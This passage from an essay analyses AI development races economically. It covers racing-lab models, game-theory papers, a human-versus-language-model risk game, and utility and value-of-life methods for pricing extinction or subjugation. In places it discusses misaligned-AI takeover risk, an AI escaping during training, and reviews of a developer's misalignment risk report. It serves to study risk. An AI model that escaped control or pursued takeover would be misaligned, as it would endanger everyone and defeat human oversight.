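Gan compares this with a common rule that sets one research share for every lab to maximise their joint value. The rule should add another month of delay as long as the month cuts cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, by at least the monthly discount rate r. Racing labs stop adding delay much earlier, once another month taken by all of them would cut it by less than

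N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of labs, κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Gan sets r at 0.25%. When each of three labs ignores the others' losses, the requirement rises to 0.75%. Competition for the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%, or 33 times what the common rule requires. The table shows the results.

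| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
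| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Racing therefore adds about 69 percentage points to the 5.8% risk under the common rule. If three racing labs face a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and racing adds about 21 points. The risk under the rule is similar in both cases, so in this model people who disagree about the total danger disagree almost entirely about how much racing adds.

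The two reasons for racing reinforce each other, and it takes both to produce a race as fast as the one in the first row. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard from its own research, they would devote 3.1% of their computing power to capability research, and the risk would be 33%. If they didn't compete for the prize but still left out part of that hazard, the risk would be 12%.

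### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 75% risk and the 18-month takeoff, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments. He also assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, and set κ to match. The model therefore calculates how much a common rule would help if labs raced at the assumed speed. It doesn't predict how fast they will race.

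The answer depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan bases that rate on another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that independent safety checks and a government cap on risk would lower the danger from 75% to 40%, and he treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause. The resulting rate of progress, 64% a year, is far above the 10% in Bostrom's main examples. It also stays constant, so after 69 months safety research has cut the hazard to less than 0.3% of its original level. If research can't reduce some of the danger, or if progress is closer to Bostrom's figure, delay would lower the risk much less.

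Other simplifications affect how long the delay needs to be. Gan counts no danger after takeoff ends and requires each lab to keep the same research share throughout. He places three-quarters of the full-speed hazard in the second half of the capability scale, which racing labs cross in about three months. A rule that let labs move quickly at first and slowed them near the end might therefore reduce the risk by a similar amount in less than 69 months.

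Requiring more safety research without limiting speed reduces the risk less than one might expect. If all three labs raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they respond by devoting 75% of their computing power to capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, since it provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

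### What one lab can achieve alone

If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs. A milder cut by one lab, to 10%, lowers the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if every lab made it.

An 18-point reduction is still large. In the earlier example of Tan's race, with catastrophe valued at −100, a state should hold back if doing so cuts the risk by more than 7 points. Gan's labs race anyway because they lose only their future profits in a catastrophe. On his figures, a lab that slows down cuts its chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1%, and its expected value falls by about a fifth. Slowing down would still be better for the lab if it counted an extra loss from catastrophe, beyond the loss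 of its whole business, of more than roughly 30% of what an equal competitor would be worth after a safe takeoff. A state that counted its citizens' deaths as a loss would easily exceed that threshold.

Restraint could achieve more if rivals also slowed down. According to UChicago Harris (2026), a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that competitors should slow down when one company credibly commits to a slower and safer approach. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that. Gan assumes that it is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals initially don't react.

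### Whether every racer can cause the disaster

The effect of one party's restraint also depends on who can cause a disaster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, compare a race in which every participant might cause a disaster with one in which only the winner can. Suppose two equal racers each have a 20% chance of building an unsafe AI. One then becomes perfectly safe, which lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 20%. The chance of disaster changes as follows.

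| Who can cause a disaster | Both take risks | One becomes perfectly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Either racer | 36% | 20% |
| Only the winner | 20% | 16% |

If either racer can cause the disaster, a careful racer removes its own contribution to the risk whether or not it wins. If only the winner can cause it, a racer that slows down makes the outcome more likely to depend on its rival's AI. This is why pausing alone lowered the risk by only three points in the earlier example based on Roussel and colleagues' model.

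Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely under either assumption, because that developer can then win without neglecting safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely if the developer spends too much of it on performance.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on the most capable AI. A disaster becomes possible when that AI passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research and institutions improve. A developer that is behind adds no danger until it takes the lead, so it gains no safety by slowing down. The leader can reduce the risk by pausing, but if its AI has already passed the threshold, some risk remains until the threshold catches up, even if everyone respects the pause.

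Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume instead that only the development of more advanced AI is dangerous, so the risk disappears as soon as both companies stop. Even then, if each company learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. In their model, part of the danger from racing comes from secrecy and would shrink if the companies could see each other's decisions quickly.

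In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, as more companies enter the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, and the chance of "doom" rises. As in Tan's model, leaving the race doesn't protect a company. UChicago Harris quotes Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, as saying this is why companies might race even when the expected value of racing is negative.

In estimating the risk of losing control of an AI, it seems reasonable to count every project near the frontier, because an AI could escape during training or internal use, before anyone has won the race. A project far behind probably adds little direct danger, though it may frighten the leading developer into hurrying. If the United States and China had similarly capable systems, either could reduce the danger by holding back, even if the other went on to win.

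### When only the reckless party loses

In all of these models, a catastrophe harms the innocent as well as the reckless. If the catastrophe in Tan's example struck only the leader, following would be worth zero instead of −20. Leading would still be worth −13, so neither state would want to lead, and a worse catastrophe would be a stronger deterrent.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause premature deployment, but can also make companies delay so that they can learn from a rival's experiments. Waiting makes sense when a failure would hurt only one company's customers or reputation, but nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone.

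*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models in a game with a private loss. In each round, two companies choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moves a company ahead 1.5 steps instead of one and gives it a larger immediate payoff. The game lasts at least five rounds and then ends at a random time. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. The loser always keeps its earnings.

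In a typical nine-round game, two companies that always choose safe development earn 59 each. If both always choose unsafe development, each can expect about 61 in the low-risk version but 7 in the high-risk version. A theoretical model of how strategies spread through a population predicts unsafe play 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60%, and 2% when it is 90%.

People didn't behave this way in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han, which supplied the human data. Their behavior didn't clearly differ between the 60% and 90% versions, and the rival's previous move was the best predictor of what a player would do next. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The seven language models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

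The human results suggest that people in a race may respond more to their rival than to the size of the risk, even when they alone would bear the loss. The results for language models are harder to interpret. A smaller model that Pham and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Changing the story around an otherwise identical game moved the model's rate of unsafe play from zero to as much as a third. The experiment also had no shared catastrophe, so it can't show whether players would take more risks when their rivals would suffer too.

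### Current estimates of the danger

Expert estimates of the overall danger are mostly well below 75%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. The surveys come from a paper led by Katja Grace that first circulated in January 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. In 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave an estimate of 75%, but he was assuming a takeoff with almost no safety effort.

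These figures measure different risks. An overall estimate includes futures in which nobody races or AI develops slowly, so it should be lower than an estimate for a reckless takeoff. It also combines the danger from racing with the danger that would exist anyway. If the total risk in a race were 10%, racing would add at most 10 percentage points and might add almost none.

Gan's main results can't simply be scaled down to the survey medians. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ leads the labs in his model to devote half their computing power to capability research. Even with no prize for speed, impatience and indifference to other labs' losses would be enough to make them go faster.

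Assessments of existing models are more reassuring, but they concern a different stage of development. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. The reviewers, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, made a best guess that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

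Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a November assessment based on much greater access, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

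These reviews are good evidence that the danger was low in July 2026, but weak evidence about a takeoff. In Gan's full-speed case, the average monthly hazard is about 15 times as high in the last three months as in the first 15 months, so the danger could rise sharply after a long quiet period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. If today's models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, faster development will remove that protection sooner and leave less time to replace it.

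## Where death, extinction and subjugation belong on a utility scale

Two governments that agreed on the chance of a catastrophe could still reach opposite decisions about racing if they disagreed about how bad it would be. CRRA utility can't settle that disagreement because it ranks amounts of consumption, and death is not an amount of consumption. Economists who want to include death have to choose where to put it on the utility scale, and their choice largely determines how much risk is acceptable in their models.

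### Two conventions for death

One convention treats death as zero consumption, which makes it an infinite loss when γ is 1 or more, so nobody should ever risk their life for money. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses an experiment in which Chanel and Chichilnisky offered people $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, exactly one of which was deadly. About half accepted, which an infinite loss would rule out. The refusals are almost as hard to explain with a finite loss, because a risk-neutral person should refuse only if they value their life at more than $220 trillion. Anyone who valued it that highly would also avoid everyday risks such as crossing a road.

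The other convention, used by Jones, sets death at zero and adds the constant ū to the utility of being alive. The choice of zero is arbitrary, but the size of ū then matters a great deal. When γ is above 1, the basic formula gives negative utility at every level of consumption, so without ū death would always be better than life. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times average US consumption, which is $40,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead fixes the point at which life is no better than death, treats it as a subsistence level that everyone exceeds, and derives the value of life from how far above it people are.

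### The income at which life is no better than death

Jones's choice of ū implies a subsistence level of its own. With today's average consumption as 1, utility at γ = 2 is 7 − 1/c. This reaches zero when c is one-seventh, or about $5,700 a year. For any γ above 1, the break-even level is

c = [1 + 6(γ − 1)]^(−1/(γ − 1)).

| Risk aversion | Yearly consumption at which life is no better than death |
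|---|---|
| Log utility (γ = 1) | $100 |
| γ = 1.5 | $2,500 |
| γ = 2 | $5,700 |
| γ = 3 | $11,000 |

The last two figures are hard to believe, because a large part of the world's population lives on less. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025) puts average income in Nigeria at $1,250 a year. Even if prices there were a third of American ones, that income would buy only what $3,750 buys in the United States, and γ = 2 would imply that the average Nigerian is better off dead.

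Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”*, faced the same problem when they compared welfare across countries. Some of their parameter values gave negative utility to people in the poorest countries, and they accept that this may understate welfare there. They also cite a study of rural Kenya, which used the value families placed on clean water to estimate that they valued averting a child's death at between $769 and $3,006. These sums are small, but any positive value implies that families thought the child's life was better than death.

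Jones's planner only raises consumption, so Jones never applies his formula to such low incomes. But γ determines how utility changes with consumption at low incomes as well as high ones. Suppose that life at Nigeria's poverty line, about $950 a year, is at least as good as death, and that a year of American life is worth six years of consumption. Then γ can be at most about 1.24, or 1.56 after the same adjustment for prices. The highest extinction risk worth taking for infinite wealth rises from 14% at γ = 2 to 23% at γ = 1.56 and 41% at γ = 1.24.

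Kaplow, in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, gives another reason to doubt a high γ. A high γ implies that the value people place on their lives rises steeply with income, but studies of labour and product markets found that 10% more income raises that value by only 5% or 6%. Kaplow finds this hard to reconcile even with a γ below 1.

But the survey by Decerf and colleagues suggests a much higher γ. They asked 20,000 people in seven countries to imagine a painless fatal disease and a drug that would prolong their lives but leave them in poverty. Someone who chooses 20 years in poverty over 10 years of their present life must think a year in poverty is worth more than half a year of their present life. Across many such choices, respondents judged losing a year of life to be about as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty, so a year in poverty keeps only about a quarter of the value of an ordinary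 year.

The study's poverty line for the United States is $16,800. In Jones's model, falling to that level from $40,000 reduces a year's utility by 14% under log utility, 23% at γ = 2 and 39% at γ = 3, all far below the survey's 75%. Matching the survey would require a γ of about 4, but life at around $15,000 a year would then be no better than death. People probably judge poverty against what they are used to. If so, no single curve can describe both Americans' dread of a fall in income and the value Nigerians place on their lives.

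### Counting years of life instead of dollars

Bostrom avoids the question of income by applying CRRA utility to remaining years of life. If a person gives up 40 years for a chance of 1,400, the highest risk of death worth taking is

1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ).

The limit falls from 97% at γ = 0 to zero at γ = 1, with most of the drop above γ = 0.5. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses γ values between 0.15 and 0.35, taken from studies of health choices, and at those values the limit is between 90% and 95%.

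The result also depends on whether we count years of life from birth or from today. A 33-year-old who dies today has already lived 33 years, so if utility depends on the length of the whole life, the choice is between a certain 73 years and a gamble on 33 or 1,433.

| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk, counting only years to come | Acceptable risk, counting the whole life |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 97% | 97% |
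| γ = 0.5 | 83% | 91% |
| γ = 0.9 | 30% | 82% |
| γ = 1 | 0% | 79% |
| γ = 2 | 0% | 44% |

Under log utility, the acceptable risk rises from zero to 79%, even though the person faces the same choice. Neither way of counting is obviously right. Bostrom's estimates of γ belong with the first column because he applies them to remaining years.

Jones's model adds up the value of each year of life, so γ captures risk aversion about consumption but not about length of life. *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life* (2004) argues that a model with risk aversion about length of life fits the available data better. It also finds that current methods give too little weight to the young, who would lose the most years if a race ended in extinction.

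### Whether extinction is worse than everyone's death

So far, extinction has counted as one death for each person alive. A purely selfish person would accept that. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), humanity faces a chance M of extinction in each period, and each person has a chance m of dying if humanity survives. Each person's total chance of death is M + m − Mm, and selfish people care only about this total, not about how much of it comes from extinction.

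*How to value a person's life* makes a moral case for the same arithmetic, arguing that the badness of deaths is proportional to their number and that the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that rational people are normally risk-averse, so they should consider a small chance of losing everyone worse than a certain loss equal to the expected number of deaths. A one-in-50-million risk of death is comparable to an American's yearly risk from sharks and worries almost nobody. But the same chance of killing all 8 billion people at once gives an expected 160 deaths. The paper concludes that a risk of global catastrophe is negligible only if the expected number of deaths is well below one.

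A different objection is that extinction also prevents all later lives. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, calculates the loss both with and without them. Multiplying $5 million per life by 6 billion people gives $30 quadrillion. The paper then counts $129,000 per person for every year the Earth has left. That comes to $774 trillion a year, which exceeds the first total in less than 40 years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also counts the whole future as lost, by giving zero utility to all the time after a civilisation-ending event.

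No data on wages or medicines can settle whether people who will never exist can lose anything, because that is a question in population ethics. But giving their losses even modest weight changes the results. In Jones's best-known case, a planner with log utility should accept a one-in-three risk of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If extinction is more than about 36% worse than the sum of individual deaths, the planner should refuse the gamble and do without the AI. At γ = 2, the highest risk worth taking for infinite wealth falls from 14% to 8% if extinction is twice as bad as the individual deaths, and to under 2% if it is ten times as bad.

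However, Bostrom thinks it far from certain that all humans would die if a misaligned superintelligence took over. Such a shared catastrophe could therefore leave people alive but powerless, which makes it harder to distinguish from conquest by a rival state.

### Subjugation as a loss of income

An economist can compare subjugation with death by asking what income would make a free life as bad as a subjugated one. This is a form of the equivalent-income method, which economists usually apply to health or length of life. The method's main attraction, according to *Measuring well being and lives worth living* (2019), is that it weighs different parts of life by how people themselves value them.

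Set the utility of death at 0 and of average American life today at 6. If citizens consider life under a rival's rule as bad as living on $20,000, $10,000 or $4,000 a year, Jones's formula gives the following utilities.

| Subjugation is as bad as living on | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| $10,000 | 4.6 | 3 | −1.5 |
| $4,000 | 3.7 | −3 | −43.5 |

A negative number means that the citizens would prefer extinction. In the second row, subjugation is a fairly mild loss under log utility but worse than death under γ = 3, even though the citizens' opinion of the rival is the same. A government could therefore conclude that defeat is worse than extinction simply because it used a high γ. That is a poor reason, because γ = 3 also implies that anyone living on less than $11,000 would be better off dead.

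The survey on poverty offers a way to avoid the formula. If people thought subjugation was as bad as poverty, life under subjugation would have a quarter of the value of their present lives, or 1.5 on this scale. Defeat would then be three-quarters as bad as extinction.

### Fates worse than death

Some models rule out negative utility by assumption. Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is never worse than a year lost to death. They accept that some destitute people might be worse off than if they were dead, but argue that governments can hardly design policies on the assumption that a poor person's death is an improvement. This rule is sensible for anti-poverty programmes, but in a model of an AI race it would mean that subjugation was never worse than extinction, however cruel the winner was.

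Survey estimates of where a life stops being better than death vary widely. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates on scales from 0 to 10, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. The lowest comes from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, who said where on a ladder life becomes worse than dying. The question's wording has a large effect. In a British pilot survey, people put the point where life is no longer worth living at 1.26, but the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance at 5.30.

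Choosing between these numbers on principle is hard. If the neutral point is 0, no life can be bad, not even one of constant agony. If it is 5, prolonging the lives of the many people who report less than 5 makes the world worse. Dupret and Plant find any number in between somewhat arbitrary. They suggest that the neutral point depends on what well-being is. If well-being is happiness, the neutral point is the middle of a happiness scale. If it is people's overall judgment of their lives, people may be entitled to set the point for themselves.

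The choice of neutral point can determine whether subjugation is better or worse than death. Suppose a free life rates 7 and a subjugated one 3. With a neutral point of 0.56, a subjugated life has 38% of the value of a free one. With the average neutral point of 2.82, it has 4%. With a neutral point of 5, a subjugated life is as far below death as a free life is above it.

Leaders who claim that their people would rather die than live under a rival should also consider how badly outsiders judge whether others would prefer death. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how strongly they wanted to keep that time. The study concerns ill health rather than oppression, but it is a reason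 to doubt that people who have lost a great deal usually prefer death.

Life under some regimes may still be worse than death. But a bad period doesn't make a whole life bad, as Jones and Klenow point out about negative utility in poor countries. Ten years of subjugation could be worse than death while they lasted and still leave most people with lives worth living.

### Conquest compared with AI catastrophe

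Other models avoid the ranking by treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, do this in a study of AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove how their owners use them, which would help states to check an agreement on AI. Two blocs have such an agreement, and keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, both race. Defeat and catastrophe are each worth 0, so neither bloc wants to cheat as long as

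value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheat's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a bloc should cheat only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning.

Aarne and Petrie admit that equating the two outcomes is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. They add that separating them could make cheating more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low. Their formula is easy to extend. If defeat is worth L, p is the risk of catastrophe and q is the cheat's chance of winning, the agreement holds as long as

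(1 − p) × [1.5q + L(1 − q)] < 1.

The table shows how likely a cheat must be to win before cheating pays.

| Value of defeat (L) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (worse than catastrophe) | 78% | 81% | 88% |
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 70% | 74% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 61% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 48% | 67% |

If defeat is worth three-quarters as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc should cheat even with slightly less than an even chance of winning. A bloc has less to fear from starting a race if it would survive defeat in reasonable comfort. The value of defeat matters less as catastrophe becomes more likely, because winner and loser are both less likely to survive. Once the risk reaches one in three, cheating is never better than keeping the agreement, whatever the value of defeat.

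This result comes from making defeat less bad while leaving the utility of catastrophe unchanged. A state might instead conclude that it had been right about defeat but had underestimated how bad catastrophe would be. If defeat stays at 0 and catastrophe falls to −1, the required chance of winning at a 10% risk rises from 74% to 81%, and cheating becomes less tempting.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a milder defeat made restraint easier. This differs from Aarne and Petrie's result because a mutual pause in Roussel's model still ends with one state losing, whereas nobody loses while Aarne and Petrie's agreement lasts. A believable promise to treat the loser well could therefore help restrain two states that are already racing, but weaken an agreement not to start. Dread of subjugation has the opposite effects. It helps hold an agreement together while each side trusts the other, but gives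 a state that suspects its rival of cheating more reason to cheat first.

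## Using the value of a statistical life to price catastrophe

Jones used the value of a statistical life (VSL) to estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Governments use VSL to decide whether safety rules justify their cost. It is a natural starting point for pricing an AI catastrophe because it is based on decades of evidence about how people trade money against danger. But most of that evidence concerns risks of around one in 10,000, and the 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is 1,500 times as large.

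### Where the official figures come from

The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying over the next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. That figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

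Economists estimate these amounts from wages, purchases and surveys. If a job carries an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more than an otherwise similar job, its workers are accepting risk at a rate of $10 million per life. Economists also look at what people pay for smoke detectors and car safety options, and ask them in surveys what they would pay to avoid a risk. Each method has weaknesses. For example, workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and people who answer a survey don't have to pay the amount they give.

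*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central estimate of the value of a statistical life as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The transport department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (DOT, 2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for 2025. The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, adjusted to the year of the analysis, but acknowledges that the underlying studies are old and may reflect outdated preferences (EPA, 2024).

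In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its air pollution rules prevent, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had reported that uncertainty for decades and does not hold its cost estimates to the same standard. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, warns that leaving out an uncertain benefit makes it look like zero. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with AI, where the probability of catastrophe is far less certain than the harm from air pollution.

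### Jones's case for spending on AI safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the risk arrives within 10 to 20 years, eliminating it could justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year.

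Jones compares this with Covid-19. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, people in the United States cut back their economic activity, and the country gave up nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that high. The comparison shows that a rich society will give up a lot to avoid a visible danger, but Jones acknowledges that it doesn't show 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home were protecting themselves directly, whereas one person's contribution to AI safety barely changes their own chance of survival.

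Jones's model allows for the possibility that spending does little to improve safety. The starting risk of extinction is 1%, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and an entire year's GDP would remove only a quarter of it. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year across these simulations. It is at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, where the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

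These sums look too high given the $10 million value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person. The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 version of the model, which uses ten years of spending to calculate how much safety the money buys but only one year to calculate the cost.

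If the model counted the cost of all ten years of spending, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk would be zero. Spending 1% of GDP a year would become worthwhile at a starting risk of about 2.6%. At the AI researchers' median estimates of 5% and 10%, the best amounts would be about 8% and 16% of GDP. Heavy spending would therefore still be justified for anyone who accepts those estimates, but mostly not for the smaller risks in the simulations.

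### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley stay closer to the small changes in risk that VSL describes. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together imply a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over the next century. From this, Shulman and Thornley calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

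They then consider a package of measures, from monitoring wastewater for new pathogens to funding AI safety research, that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even at $7 million per life and a discount rate of 7% a year, those lives are worth $646 billion. On the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

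The calculation is deliberately cautious. It ignores foreign lives, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Its weak point is that the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is a judgment, although the package's benefits would still cover its cost if the reduction were only about 0.06 points. Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so the result is little help in deciding what a slowdown in AI would be worth.

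But the same method can price a slowdown that changes the risk only slightly. At $14.1 million per life, a slowdown that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $14,100 to each American, or a sixth of annual GDP per person.

### Why the price cannot simply be scaled up

At the same rate, removing a 15% risk would be worth $2.1 million per person, or about 25 years of GDP per person. Hardly anyone could pay that. The rate has to fall as the risk grows, because each payment leaves a person poorer and makes the next dollar harder to give up.

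Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculates how quickly willingness to pay per unit of risk reduction falls as the reduction gets larger, for someone with $60,000 to spend and a VSL of $10 million. This person would pay about $990 to cut the risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, about $9,200 to cut it by one in 1,000, and $48,600 to cut it by one in 100. The average rate falls from $9.9 million per life for the smallest cut to $4.9 million for the largest. Hammitt doubts that a household could reduce its other spending enough to pay $48,600.

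Someone who can pay over a lifetime can afford more. Suppose life is worth six years' consumption for each year lived, and a person can give up a fixed share of all future consumption to remove an immediate risk of death. Under log utility, the most they should pay is

share of consumption = 1 − e^(−6 × risk).

Removing a 1% risk is worth about 6% of consumption, removing a 10% risk 45%, and removing a 50% risk 95%. Scaling the 1% figure in proportion to the risk would have given 60% for the 10% risk and 300% for the 50% risk.

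### Paying for safety and accepting danger

People can also ask for compensation to accept a risk, as workers do when they take dangerous jobs for higher pay. This compensation nearly equals the payment to avoid the risk when the risk is very small, but the two differ greatly when it is large. People can't pay more than they have, but there is no such limit on the compensation they can require. They also require more because each added dollar is worth less to them and they can enjoy the money only if they survive. The table compares the two amounts, again with life worth six years' consumption.

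| Risk of death | Share of consumption to remove it, log utility | Share to remove it, γ = 2 | Consumption needed to accept it, log utility | Consumption needed to accept it, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6% | 1.06 times today's | 1.06 times today's |
| 10% | 45% | 38% | 1.9 times | 3 times |
| 15% | 59% | 47% | 2.9 times | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 403 times | No amount is enough |

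At γ = 2, nothing can compensate a person for a 15% risk, because it exceeds the one-in-seven limit from Jones's formula. Yet the same person would pay only 47% of consumption to remove it. Hammitt's formula gives a similar gap in dollars. A person who would pay $48,600 to remove a 1% risk for one year would want about $260,000 to accept an extra 1% risk.

The compensation people would require to accept a risk seems a better measure for the gamble of racing than the amount they would pay to reduce it. Racing adds a danger, and the promised wealth is the compensation, which people receive only if they survive. The amount they would pay is the right measure for the question Jones asked in 2025, which was how much to spend on making an AI safer when developers are going to build it anyway.

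A supporter of racing could argue that the race has already begun, so a settlement should be valued at what people would pay to remove an existing danger. That would let a developer make safety look less valuable just by starting first. What people would pay also depends on what they can afford, and limited means are a poor reason to discount the objections of those who never agreed to the risk. A government can avoid choosing a payment measure by comparing the expected utility of racing and restraint directly.

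The one-in-seven limit also depends on the official figures. An average 40-year-old American has 40.7 years left, so $14.1 million comes to about $346,000 per year of life, roughly six times the $56,000 that Jones gives for consumption per person in 2023. But Kearsley discounts later years at 3% and puts the value of a year of life at $611,000, about 11 times consumption. With that ratio, the limit at γ = 2 falls to one in 12.

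### Differences between rich and poor

Income affects VSL more than almost anything else. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* draws on 277 studies from 49 countries. Its average VSL is about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and between $7.1 million and $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, estimate $0.36 million for low-income countries, $10.29 million for high-income countries and $3.76 million for the world, after adjusting for price differences. They extrapolate from the United States by assuming that VSL in every country is 156 times annual income per person. They found only 17 studies for low- and lower-middle-income countries.

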